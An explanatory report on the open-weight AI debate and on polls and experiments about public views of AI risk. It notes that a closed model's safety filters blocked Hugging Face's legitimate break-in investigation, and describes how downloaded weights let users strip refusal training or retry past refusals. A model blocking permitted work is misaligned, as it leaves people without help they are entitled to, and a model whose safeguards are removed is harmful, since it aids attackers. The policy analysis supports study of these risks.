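# Public and expert opinion on open-weight AI release, and how safety arguments from outside machine learning are received

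## What is an open-weight release, and who argues about it?

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, many billions of them in the largest models, and they determine how it responds to a user's input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that this training is very resource-intensive. Anyone who downloads the weights has the working model without having paid to train it. Companies, governments, researchers and campaigners disagree about whether developers should keep publishing weights as models grow more capable, and many of the arguments for caution come from people who have never built a model.

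### What the file allows

A person who downloads the weights and has enough computing power can run the model privately, without an account or a connection to the developer. They can also share copies of the weights and change the model by fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as adapting a model by training it on additional data after its initial training. A clinic might fine-tune a model on notes written in its own style, and someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

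Running or fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), and most people don't have the equipment. Many users therefore go to a hosting firm such as Together AI or Fireworks, which can take the public weights and offer the model to its own customers (Manhattan Institute, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*). But smaller models catch up fairly soon. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier (the most capable models of the day) within a year or less.

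A closed model runs only on servers that its provider controls. Users reach it through an app or an application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. Every request passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the model.

Strictly speaking, open-source AI requires the developer to publish the model's code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it, as well as its weights. Newspapers and pollsters often use the phrase loosely for anything downloadable, and Tse and colleagues note that most models with the label are only open-weight. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* objects to blurring the two because, when a developer keeps data and code back, users inherit its design decisions as defaults and may be unable to audit or repair the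 model fully. A developer can also publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, but such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues, for example, cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

Some companies have switched between open and closed releases. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025, while Meta went from the open Llama series to the closed Muse Spark in 2026, as the Japanese trade site @IT recounts in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. By then Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai made most of the strongest open-weight models, and their progress led that summer to a dispute in Washington over restrictions.

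### The case for release

Some research requires a model's weights. The usual example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because a closed model's interface returns only outputs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, mentions in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its transparency team does this kind of work. With the weights, outsiders can also check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour and, as Tse and colleagues add, attack the model with the same tools criminals would use. They cannot repeat the training unless the developer also publishes the data and code.

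Public weights also put pressure on prices, because any firm with servers can sell access to the same model. The Manhattan Institute argues that competition among those firms pushes the price towards the cost of computing. In AISI's testing, for example, Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that both models solved every time.

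A firm that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data there, and no supplier can alter the model or discontinue it. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* gives the example of AT&T, where open models handle about a quarter of AI use and may eventually handle 80 percent. It also describes a 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with a closed model, but the material triggered safety filters that blocked the analysis. The company then completed the investigation with a Z.ai model running on its own infrastructure.

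There is also a political reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that only open weights make an AI truly the user's property, rather than something a company lends on its own terms.

### The case against

All of these advantages require the developer to give up control, and the objections start with that loss of control. A closed provider trains its model to refuse harmful requests, filters traffic, watches for suspicious patterns and bans users. AISI points out that the last three measures depend on controlling access, and that people with the weights can often undo the refusal training easily. When AISI tested two leading open models, safeguards barely got in the way. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers simply tried again. Once somebody publishes a version without the safeguards, others can use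 it without knowing how to remove them. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident.

The developer also cannot see what people do with the model, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an attack back to a user. Tse and colleagues add that a closed provider can embed a hidden mark in the text or images its model produces, whereas someone running an open-weight model at home can leave the mark out, which makes forged material harder to recognise.

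Open-weight release is also permanent. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot withdraw them once they are out. If researchers find a dangerous flaw after release, the provider of a closed model can repair it for all users at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it.

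Critics of release also doubt that open models favour defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the view of Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

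### Marginal risk

Both lists can be accurate and still leave open whether a particular release is a good idea. A model that can help with a crime may add nothing to what criminals can do already. Marginal risk is the part that the release adds:

marginal risk = P(harm with the release) − P(harm without the release)

P is probability. Both terms refer to the same harm over the same period, and the second describes the world as it would otherwise have been, including its search engines, textbooks and existing models.

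Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a procedure for assessing this difference, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. An analyst first specifies the threat, then works out how much of that risk exists without open models and what defences already deal with it. The analyst then examines the evidence on how much risk the weights add, judges how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

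An invented example shows how much the second term matters. A model called Lockpick can find and exploit flaws in hospital booking software. The harm is at least one attack in the coming year that shuts down a hospital's systems for a week.

- In one world, criminals have nothing comparable. The chance of such an attack is 2 percent without the release and 12 percent with it, so the marginal risk is 10 percentage points.
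- In another world, a rival published an equally capable model six months ago. The chance is already 12 percent, Lockpick raises it to 12.2 percent, and the marginal risk is 0.2 points.

The file is the same in both worlds, and a tester could give the same alarming demonstration with it in either. The difference could even be negative, if hospitals used Lockpick to find and fix the flaws before anyone attacked.

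Marginal risk is harder to judge when only a closed company offers the same ability. If criminals can easily get round the company's safeguards, the starting figure is close to 12 percent and the release adds little risk. If the safeguards hold, the starting figure is close to 2 percent and the release adds a great deal. Two people who agree entirely about Lockpick can therefore still disagree about its marginal risk, because they have different views of how well closed models resist misuse.

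Marginal reasoning also has a weakness, because small risks accumulate. If fifty developers release models one after another and each release adds 0.2 points to the existing risk, no single release looks like much of a problem, but together they add 10 points.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that research could not yet establish the marginal risk of open models for misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. People draw opposite conclusions from this lack of evidence. The American Action Forum weighs limited and sometimes speculative evidence of risk against benefits that are already visible. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for proof could be a serious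 mistake because nobody can take back a release. Better measurement would narrow this disagreement but probably not end it, since part of it is about who has the burden of proof.

### How far open models trail closed ones

What a release adds depends heavily on how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. Most 2026 estimates of the lag are between three and seven months.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its general capability index between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the current open leader's score. By this measure, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. It had been 64 days behind when its weights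 were released a month earlier, because the gap grows between open releases. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger.

The lag looks longer in hacking. AISI estimated in July that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short, narrow tasks, but in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The tests differ, so the two results together do not show that the gap has widened again.

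Raw scores can make the gap between open and closed models look more dramatic. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports 65 points for the best closed model and 47 for the best open one on a widely used index. When closed models improve quickly, a lag of a few months is enough to produce a difference of that size. The article's figure of nine months is a projection that assumes Chinese developers will have less access to advanced chips and fewer chances for distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one's outputs.

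AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with access to closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Alexander, who assumes a lag of about six months, sees it as one reason not to put political effort into a ban now.

### Who argues, and from where

Four audiences judge these arguments: the general public, AI researchers, software engineers who build products with models, and specialists in other fields, such as biosecurity or philosophy. An outside argument is a safety argument made by someone who does not do machine-learning research or engineering. If a virologist and a programmer gave the same reason for withholding a model, only the virologist's would count as an outside argument.

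A technical critic is a machine-learning researcher or engineer who rejects or doubts a safety argument about AI. If such a critic rejects a virologist's argument because she has never trained a model, without addressing its premises, that is a dismissal on grounds of expertise.

Closed-model companies also argue for limits, but they are not outsiders to machine learning. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic, argued that Z.ai had released a model with strong hacking abilities and no meaningful safeguards. Critics can object that Anthropic sells a competing product, though they can't sensibly claim that its researchers know nothing about models. Anyone who stops at that objection without looking at the tests is dismissing the argument because of the company's motive. Supporters of open release can be dismissed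 the same way, since Nvidia publishes open models and sells the chips that run them.

Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, is a separate subject from open weights, although the two are often discussed together. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Alexander worries about a takeover by superintelligent AI but describes himself as neutral on open weights, and he reported in August 2026 that most AI safety organisations had quietly stayed neutral too. A survey showing that people fear AI in general is therefore weak evidence of whether they want companies to stop publishing weights.

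## What does the public think about releasing AI models openly?

Pollsters have rarely asked the public about open release. The clearest result is from a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank that campaigns for caution in AI development. A search found no poll questions on open weights from 2025 or 2026. Newer polls cover AI and its regulation in general, so they give only indirect evidence of opinion on open release.

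### The 2023 poll

The AI Policy Institute commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,118 American voters online in early September 2023. According to the institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47 percent opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23 percent supported it.

AIPI's announcement paraphrases the question instead of quoting it, but a note at the end explains how AIPI drafted it. AIPI was asking about the publication of weights, but expected that most respondents would not know the word "weights", so it simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision".

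The question's wording may have affected the answers more than slightly. A voter who has never heard of model weights could take open-sourcing to mean publishing a program's code or letting everybody use a chatbot for free, neither of which is the same as publishing weights. If the question also contained the word "powerful", as the announcement does, some respondents probably pictured a system more dangerous than anything available in 2023.

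Sampling error is a smaller worry. AIPI gives a margin of 3.2 points, which applies to a single percentage. The 24-point lead is a difference between two percentages from the same sample and needs its own margin:

margin of the lead = 1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n]

Here p₁ is the share opposed (0.47), p₂ the share in favour (0.23) and n the number of respondents. The formula gives 4.7 points for a simple random sample. AIPI's published margin is slightly wider than that of a simple random sample of the same size, and scaling the result up to match gives about 5 points. If the online sample behaved like a random one, the lead was probably between 19 and 29 points.

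About 30 percent of respondents took no side. To produce a tie, they would have had to split nine to one in favour of open release (27 points to 3). So the undecided respondents don't overturn the result either, provided that the other 70 percent gave their real views. The margin of error can't show whether they did, because it covers only chance differences in who was sampled.

The rest of the survey gives some reason for doubt. Respondents split 71 to 29 percent on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and 68 to 31 on whether companies that call for strict safety controls have the public's interest at heart. Those figures add up to 100 and 99, so AIPI apparently offered no way to abstain. People will pick a side when they have to, but 30 percent didn't pick one on open-sourcing, which suggests how many would rather abstain when they can.

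The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, a second announcement from the same survey, reports that 65 percent of respondents thought it more important to keep AI away from bad actors, while 22 percent favored providing its benefits to everyone. Daniel Colson, the institute's director, concluded that voters worry about how many people have access to AI. That is a fair reading of the general attitude, but a voter could put bad actors first and still accept a particular open release if she thought criminals already had something just as good.

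### Later questions that touch on openness

In late June 2024 AIPI polled 1,040 Americans and shared the results exclusively with TIME, which reported that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI. The article gives neither the question nor a percentage for this finding. It describes open-source AI as the release of source code, a confusion that respondents to the 2023 question might have shared.

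In the article's figures on a broader question, three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. AIPI's description of the careful approach included preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use. People who chose it therefore accepted some limit on release, but the question had no option for voters who wanted slow, careful and open development.

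A few weeks later, Politico's newsletter *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reported a more relevant AIPI poll. Voters chose between a more secure model that would help the country compete with China and a less secure one that would possibly be better for free speech. They preferred the more secure model by 43 points, which the newsletter took as a sign that few people share the free-speech case for open-source AI. But the wording made it almost impossible for that case to win, because it described the open option as less secure and said only that it *might* protect speech. When the pollsters asked instead whether Donald Trump should prioritise staying ahead of China or keeping Americans safe from AI, voters chose safety by 15 points, so the same people could look mainly worried about China or mainly worried about AI depending on the question.

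In January 2025, pollsters for the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people whether exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries should be illegal (*AIPI Toplines*, 2025). Respondents first read arguments for and against a ban. One argument against it was that export controls would be hard to enforce without threatening open-source models. Sixty-three percent wanted the ban, 15 percent did not and 23 percent didn't know.

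Taken literally, that ban would rule out publishing the weights of a powerful model, since people in China could download them. Few respondents are likely to have considered this. They were probably thinking of a company selling a product to China, so majority support for the ban doesn't mean that most people oppose publishing weights.

### Answers made up on the spot

Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer that a respondent makes up on the spot. People give such answers in good faith when asked about a subject they have never considered. They work out something reasonable from the question's wording, and may answer differently if asked again a month later in different words.

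Many people probably don't have a settled opinion on open weights. The policy is technical, its effects depend on what other models exist, and most people have no reason to think about it. Many people miss even the AI disputes that make front-page news. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults for ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War.

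Many people are also unsure which country leads in AI, although much of the argument over open weights is about Chinese models. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI, 36 percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent called them equal and a third were not sure. People who use chatbots were less likely to be unsure (28 percent) than those who don't (38 percent).

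Non-attitudes make wording matter more, because the wording supplies most of what the respondent has to go on. Consider two invented questions about open weights:

- Should companies be allowed to publish powerful AI models that anyone in the world can download and nobody can recall?
- Should companies be allowed to publish AI models so that universities, hospitals and small firms can run them without depending on a large technology company?

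Both describe open release accurately. A campaigner on either side would know which one to pay for.

### The polls on SB 1047

Polls about a real bill test public opinion better than polls about hypothetical policies. California's Senate Bill 1047, proposed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions, and opponents said it would hurt open-source AI. Several groups with different interests polled Californians about it within a few months.

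The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,000 Californians in July for its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Respondents read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. They also read arguments from both sides, including the worry that such laws would hurt small and open-source developers most. The bill was supported by 59 percent and opposed by 20 percent. In the institute's August *Poll*, support was 65 percent and opposition 25 percent.

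That same month, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) found nearly the reverse, with 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, told 1,005 likely voters that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. It also mentioned the fear that companies would take jobs out of California, but didn't tell respondents what the bill was meant to prevent. In the previous question, it had told them that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

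The American Prospect reported that the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting this poll and did not at first publish the full results. A Chamber representative replied that the question came directly from the bill's language. But the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, which excludes most small startups. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, complained that the question "describes a made-up bill".

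AIPI then wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. The question, quoted in full in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, began with opponents' belief that the bill would centralise power in the industry and harm open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and even safety research. The supporters' case about cyberattacks and biological weapons followed. Of the 1,018 likely voters polled, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

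Three Californian universities also asked about the bill in a general election survey in September 2024. According to USC's *State poll* (2024), 56.9 percent of 1,685 likely voters supported it and 14.7 percent opposed it.

| Poll (2024) | Support | Oppose | No side | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute, August | 65% | 25% | 10% | 72% |
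| Rosenblatt, August | 28% | 46% | 26% | 38% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, September | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |
| USC and two other universities, September | 57% | 15% | 28% | 79% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. The polls are not strictly comparable, because the legislature amended the bill over the summer and the samples differ. Still, four of the five produced fairly similar results, and the outlier used by far the most lopsided description.

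A sponsor can affect a poll by choosing the questions, their order and which results to publish. Support for SB 1047 appears to vary with who sponsored the poll. It was highest in polls commissioned by the bill's backers. The American Prospect mentions 77 percent support in a poll for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, and Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80 percent of voters nationwide wanted the governor to sign the bill. Support was next highest in AIPI's polls, followed by the universities' and then the Chamber's.

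Part of that pattern disappears when undecided respondents are excluded. Among people who took a side, the universities found slightly more support than AIPI did. Ball's involvement in the wording hardly changed AIPI's result either. AIPI says it fills the need for an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", so there is good reason to check its questions carefully. On SB 1047, however, its results held up in these comparisons. That makes its 2023 result on open-sourcing somewhat more credible, although nobody with the opposite interest seems to have run their own version of that question.

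The share of respondents who took no side on the same bill in the same state ranged from 10 to 28 percent across polls taken within about three months. That difference is much larger than sampling error, so the share who report an opinion evidently depends a good deal on how the pollster asks.

In AIPI's July survey, 22 percent of respondents were not sure whether they supported the bill, and 38 percent were not sure how their representatives should vote on it. AIPI also asked the same respondents whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" option. Almost everyone answered, and 60 percent called it just right. So about a fifth of the sample judged how aggressive the bill was after saying they didn't know whether they supported it.

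None of these questions measured support for open weights directly, since a person could favour safety tests for the largest models and also want developers to publish the models that pass. One item in the joint poll comes closer. Fifty-four percent of respondents were more concerned about bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, and 31 percent were more concerned about the concentration of power in Big Tech and closed-source models. That ratio, a little under two to one, is close to the 2023 split on open-sourcing. Because a critic of regulation helped write the item, it is probably the best evidence after 2023 that the main argument for caution appeals to more people than the main argument for openness. However, the poll covered only Californians, and the item asked them to compare two worries, not to choose a policy.

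### The mood in 2026

Polls from 2026 show broad support for regulating AI. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 89 percent of its 1,690 respondents supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 percent wanted the federal government to have the authority to block a risky system.

The month before, the AI Policy Institute had surveyed 1,007 likely voters for its *AI Toplines* (2026). Seventy-one percent supported a bill to require safety tests before the most powerful systems are released, including tests of whether bad actors could weaponise them, and 13 percent opposed it. Sixty-five percent preferred a compulsory government review to a voluntary one. The institute did not ask about open weights.

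Wording probably explains some of the differences between these numbers. AIPI asked about three statements on losing control of AI without giving an opposing argument, including one calling for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems, and 82 to 86 percent agreed. Support was lower, at 55 to 71 percent, on the eight policy questions that gave arguments for and against. The two sets of questions cover different subjects, so the gap can't be attributed to wording alone. Fox News cautions under its 2026 results that the wording and order of questions can influence them.

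Counterarguments lower support for AI regulation but usually don't eliminate it. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that survey respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five regulatory proposals. The next section covers experiments on how far particular arguments and speakers change people's views.

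The options a poll offers can affect its results even more than the arguments do. In AIPI's June poll, 63 percent chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems, and 17 percent chose no regulation. When AIPI offered the same ban alongside safety guardrails for the most advanced models, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the guardrails. If a poll on open weights offered only "allow" and "forbid", many people who would prefer "allow after testing" might well choose "forbid".

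People seem to have become more wary of AI. The share who were "mostly concerned" about it rose from 24 percent in AIPI's January 2025 poll to 34 percent in June 2026. The share who preferred a ban to no regulation rose from 48 to 63 percent. The second sample consisted of likely voters, but the first was not described that way, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain.

One apparent shift against open access is much less trustworthy, because AIPI changed the wording of an answer between its two polls. Both times, it asked whether policy should give priority to keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies or to giving developers the freedom to innovate. The share choosing the first answer rose from 52 to 71 percent, but by 2026 AIPI had added "maintaining America's strategic advantage" to that answer. Someone who thinks that American open-weight models help the country compete with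 China could choose it and still support open release.

### From the general mood to open weights

In these polls, most Americans say they want someone outside the company to examine the most powerful models before release, and most would let the government block a dangerous one. With open weights, such a review would have to happen before publication. The polls show only that most Americans would probably oppose a leading developer publishing a model that had failed an independent safety test.

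The polls don't show what the public thinks about releasing a model that passes. They are also mostly about "the most advanced" or "the most powerful" systems. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, so it isn't clear whether respondents would put them in that group. The pollsters also didn't mention the privacy and price advantages of open models. People might answer differently if they knew about those advantages, or if they knew how easily users can remove a model's safeguards.

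Eighty-six percent of AIPI's respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but they did not necessarily oppose open weights for those systems. No developer can switch off copies of a model on other people's computers, but respondents may not have known about this conflict, and some might have given up the switch if they had. AIPI's earlier SB 1047 survey asked about a narrower duty to be able to shut down copies in the developer's own possession, which an open-weight developer could meet.

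Distrust of the industry is just as hard to interpret. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent said that regulations drafted by the industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent said they mainly protect the public. People who distrust the industry in this way might doubt a company's assurance that its weights are safe to publish, but they might equally suspect that a closed-model company asking for limits on open weights wants to get rid of a cheaper competitor.

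## Which arguments and speakers change the public's mind about AI risk?

A poll records what people think but can't show what made them think it. Someone who has heard a lot about AI disasters may worry because of what she heard, or she may have sought it out because she was already worried. Experimenters get round this problem by choosing at random who receives which message and then asking everyone the same questions. In large groups other differences tend to even out, and the effect of a message is a subtraction:

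effect of a message = average answer with it − average answer without it

The available experiments are about AI and its risks in general, not open weights. Nearly all the results are immediate reactions, collected in the same session or on the same evening, and none of the researchers report checking weeks later whether a change had lasted.

### Everyday benefits and harms

In May 2024, researchers funded by Georgia State University surveyed 3,165 Americans, using a panel matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Others read an article about the harm AI would do in the same areas, such as students never learning to write. A control group of 1,330 people read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The table shows how each article's readers differed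 from the control group.

| Question (scale of 1 to 7) | Benefits article | Harms article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's future effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for the further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no clear effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications | no clear effect | +0.31 |

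The harms article changed beliefs about AI twice as much as the benefits article did. A fall of 0.80 points is about 13 percent of the scale's range. Demand for regulation rose by only 3 or 4 percent of the range. Most Americans already favour regulating AI, so an article may have little room to raise support further.

None of these experiments asked directly about open weights. The closest question, about releasing applications, is only loosely related because it doesn't distinguish an app that a company can withdraw from published model weights, which it can't.

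Each article combined several arguments, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. The survey also ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no such cutoff, so the article readers who remained may have been more patient than the control group. Outside a survey, many readers would have read only the headline.

A single sentence seems to change opinion much less than an article does. Bingaman and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, told some respondents that AI could solve many of the world's problems and others that it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59 percent after the hopeful sentence, 55 percent after the frightening one and 58 percent with neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. These sentences and the later articles differ in subject as well as length, so length may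 not fully explain the difference in effect.

### Extinction as an argument

Critics of extinction warnings say the warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

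Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a scale of 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31, which could be chance after correcting for the 69 hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Without a correction, about three of those would look true by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, even if none were.

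Reading about existential risk didn't consistently lower people's concern about present harms. In the second experiment, those who read about it rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

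These results only partly address the critics' concern. A reader can raise one rating without lowering another, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction warnings could still crowd out other subjects in both.

Longer texts about catastrophe also seem to change some opinions, although the evidence comes from a weaker study design. Hou, Hao and colleagues questioned 97 people before and after they read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing.

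The Bayes factor for the view of society was about 147,000, meaning the answers were about 147,000 times more probable if average opinion had changed than if it hadn't. This measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The result on safety testing is less certain because the researchers asked different questions before and after, and in the same order for everyone. The evidence was inconclusive on fear of losing control of AI, though a text about catastrophe might seem most likely to increase that fear.

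That study mainly tested the effect of describing AI systems in human terms, as thinking and deciding, a practice some scholars blame for misleading the public. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems that either used or avoided such language. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 outcomes, at least within a single sitting.

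The best tone for advocates may depend on the policy they want. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about existential and catastrophic risk raised perceived risk the most. A hopeful message increased support for regulation more, apparently because it also persuaded people that regulation could work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

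*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues more broadly against extinction appeals, which it says have attracted press coverage without mobilising the public. Part of its evidence is that public interest in regulation did not clearly grow after well-publicised warnings. That is a fair reason to doubt the appeals work, but it doesn't show how much interest there would have been without the warnings.

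A real incident may make arguments about AI catastrophe easier to believe. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups and dial tests, in which people turn a dial to record their reactions as they listen. The consultants had planned to start from people's existing worries about AI and move on to catastrophe, but found that they also needed an example of actual harm to make catastrophe plausible. They used the break-in at Hugging Face. In the same round, they also began to acknowledge that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Because the consultants made both changes at once, it's hard to isolate the effect of the break-in example.

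### Who delivers the message

Experiments that vary the speaker are much rarer. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment from either a scientist or a journalist. Positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation, but the speaker made very little difference. However, neither speaker had an obvious financial stake, and the subject was not catastrophic risk. The public might still react differently to the same warning about extinction if it came from an AI executive rather than a campaigner.

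Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, comes closer to that comparison. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risk from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular-science influencers. The survey measured how credible they found the information, how much they feared AI and how much they trusted AI and science. The data release describes this design but doesn't include findings.

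Even a full analysis could miss modest effects. Each source had about 106 participants, and the smallest difference between two such groups that a standard test would detect four times out of five is roughly

2.8 × √(2/106) ≈ 0.4 standard deviations

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary. If scientists were only slightly more persuasive than companies, an experiment of this size would probably not show it.

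People may also respond to disagreement among speakers. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on some AI research, and mentioned that some technology leaders wanted one and others did not. Fifty-one percent supported a pause, compared with 58 to 61 percent in YouGov's polls. The mention of dissenting leaders may not explain the difference, because 60 percent of respondents still supported a pause in a YouGov version that also included a statement of opposition. The samples differed too, and nobody assigned the wordings at random across the two organisations.

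Advocates sometimes attack AI companies' motives. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute advises them to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people can design AI to serve the public. Its recommendations are based on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024 (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). FrameWorks wanted messages that help people understand AI's social effects, such as bias, and these might do little for an argument about catastrophe or open weights.

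### The reasons people give for disagreeing

If people distrust those who warn about AI, some of them might say so when asked why they disagree. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it. Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 Americans and, in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme. An explanation could count under more than one theme.

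| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

These themes don't include lack of expertise or suspicion of motive, so Rethink Priorities gives no percentage for either, although a few people may have mentioned them in passing. The closest theme is science fiction, which about ten people raised. One of them thought the people behind the warning watched too many films, which dismisses the speakers without addressing what they said.

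The public may still care who is speaking. The statement's text names no speaker, so anyone who saw only the text had no particular speaker to distrust. Respondents who knew about the signatories had little reason to dismiss them as ignorant about AI, though they could have asked what the executives stood to gain.

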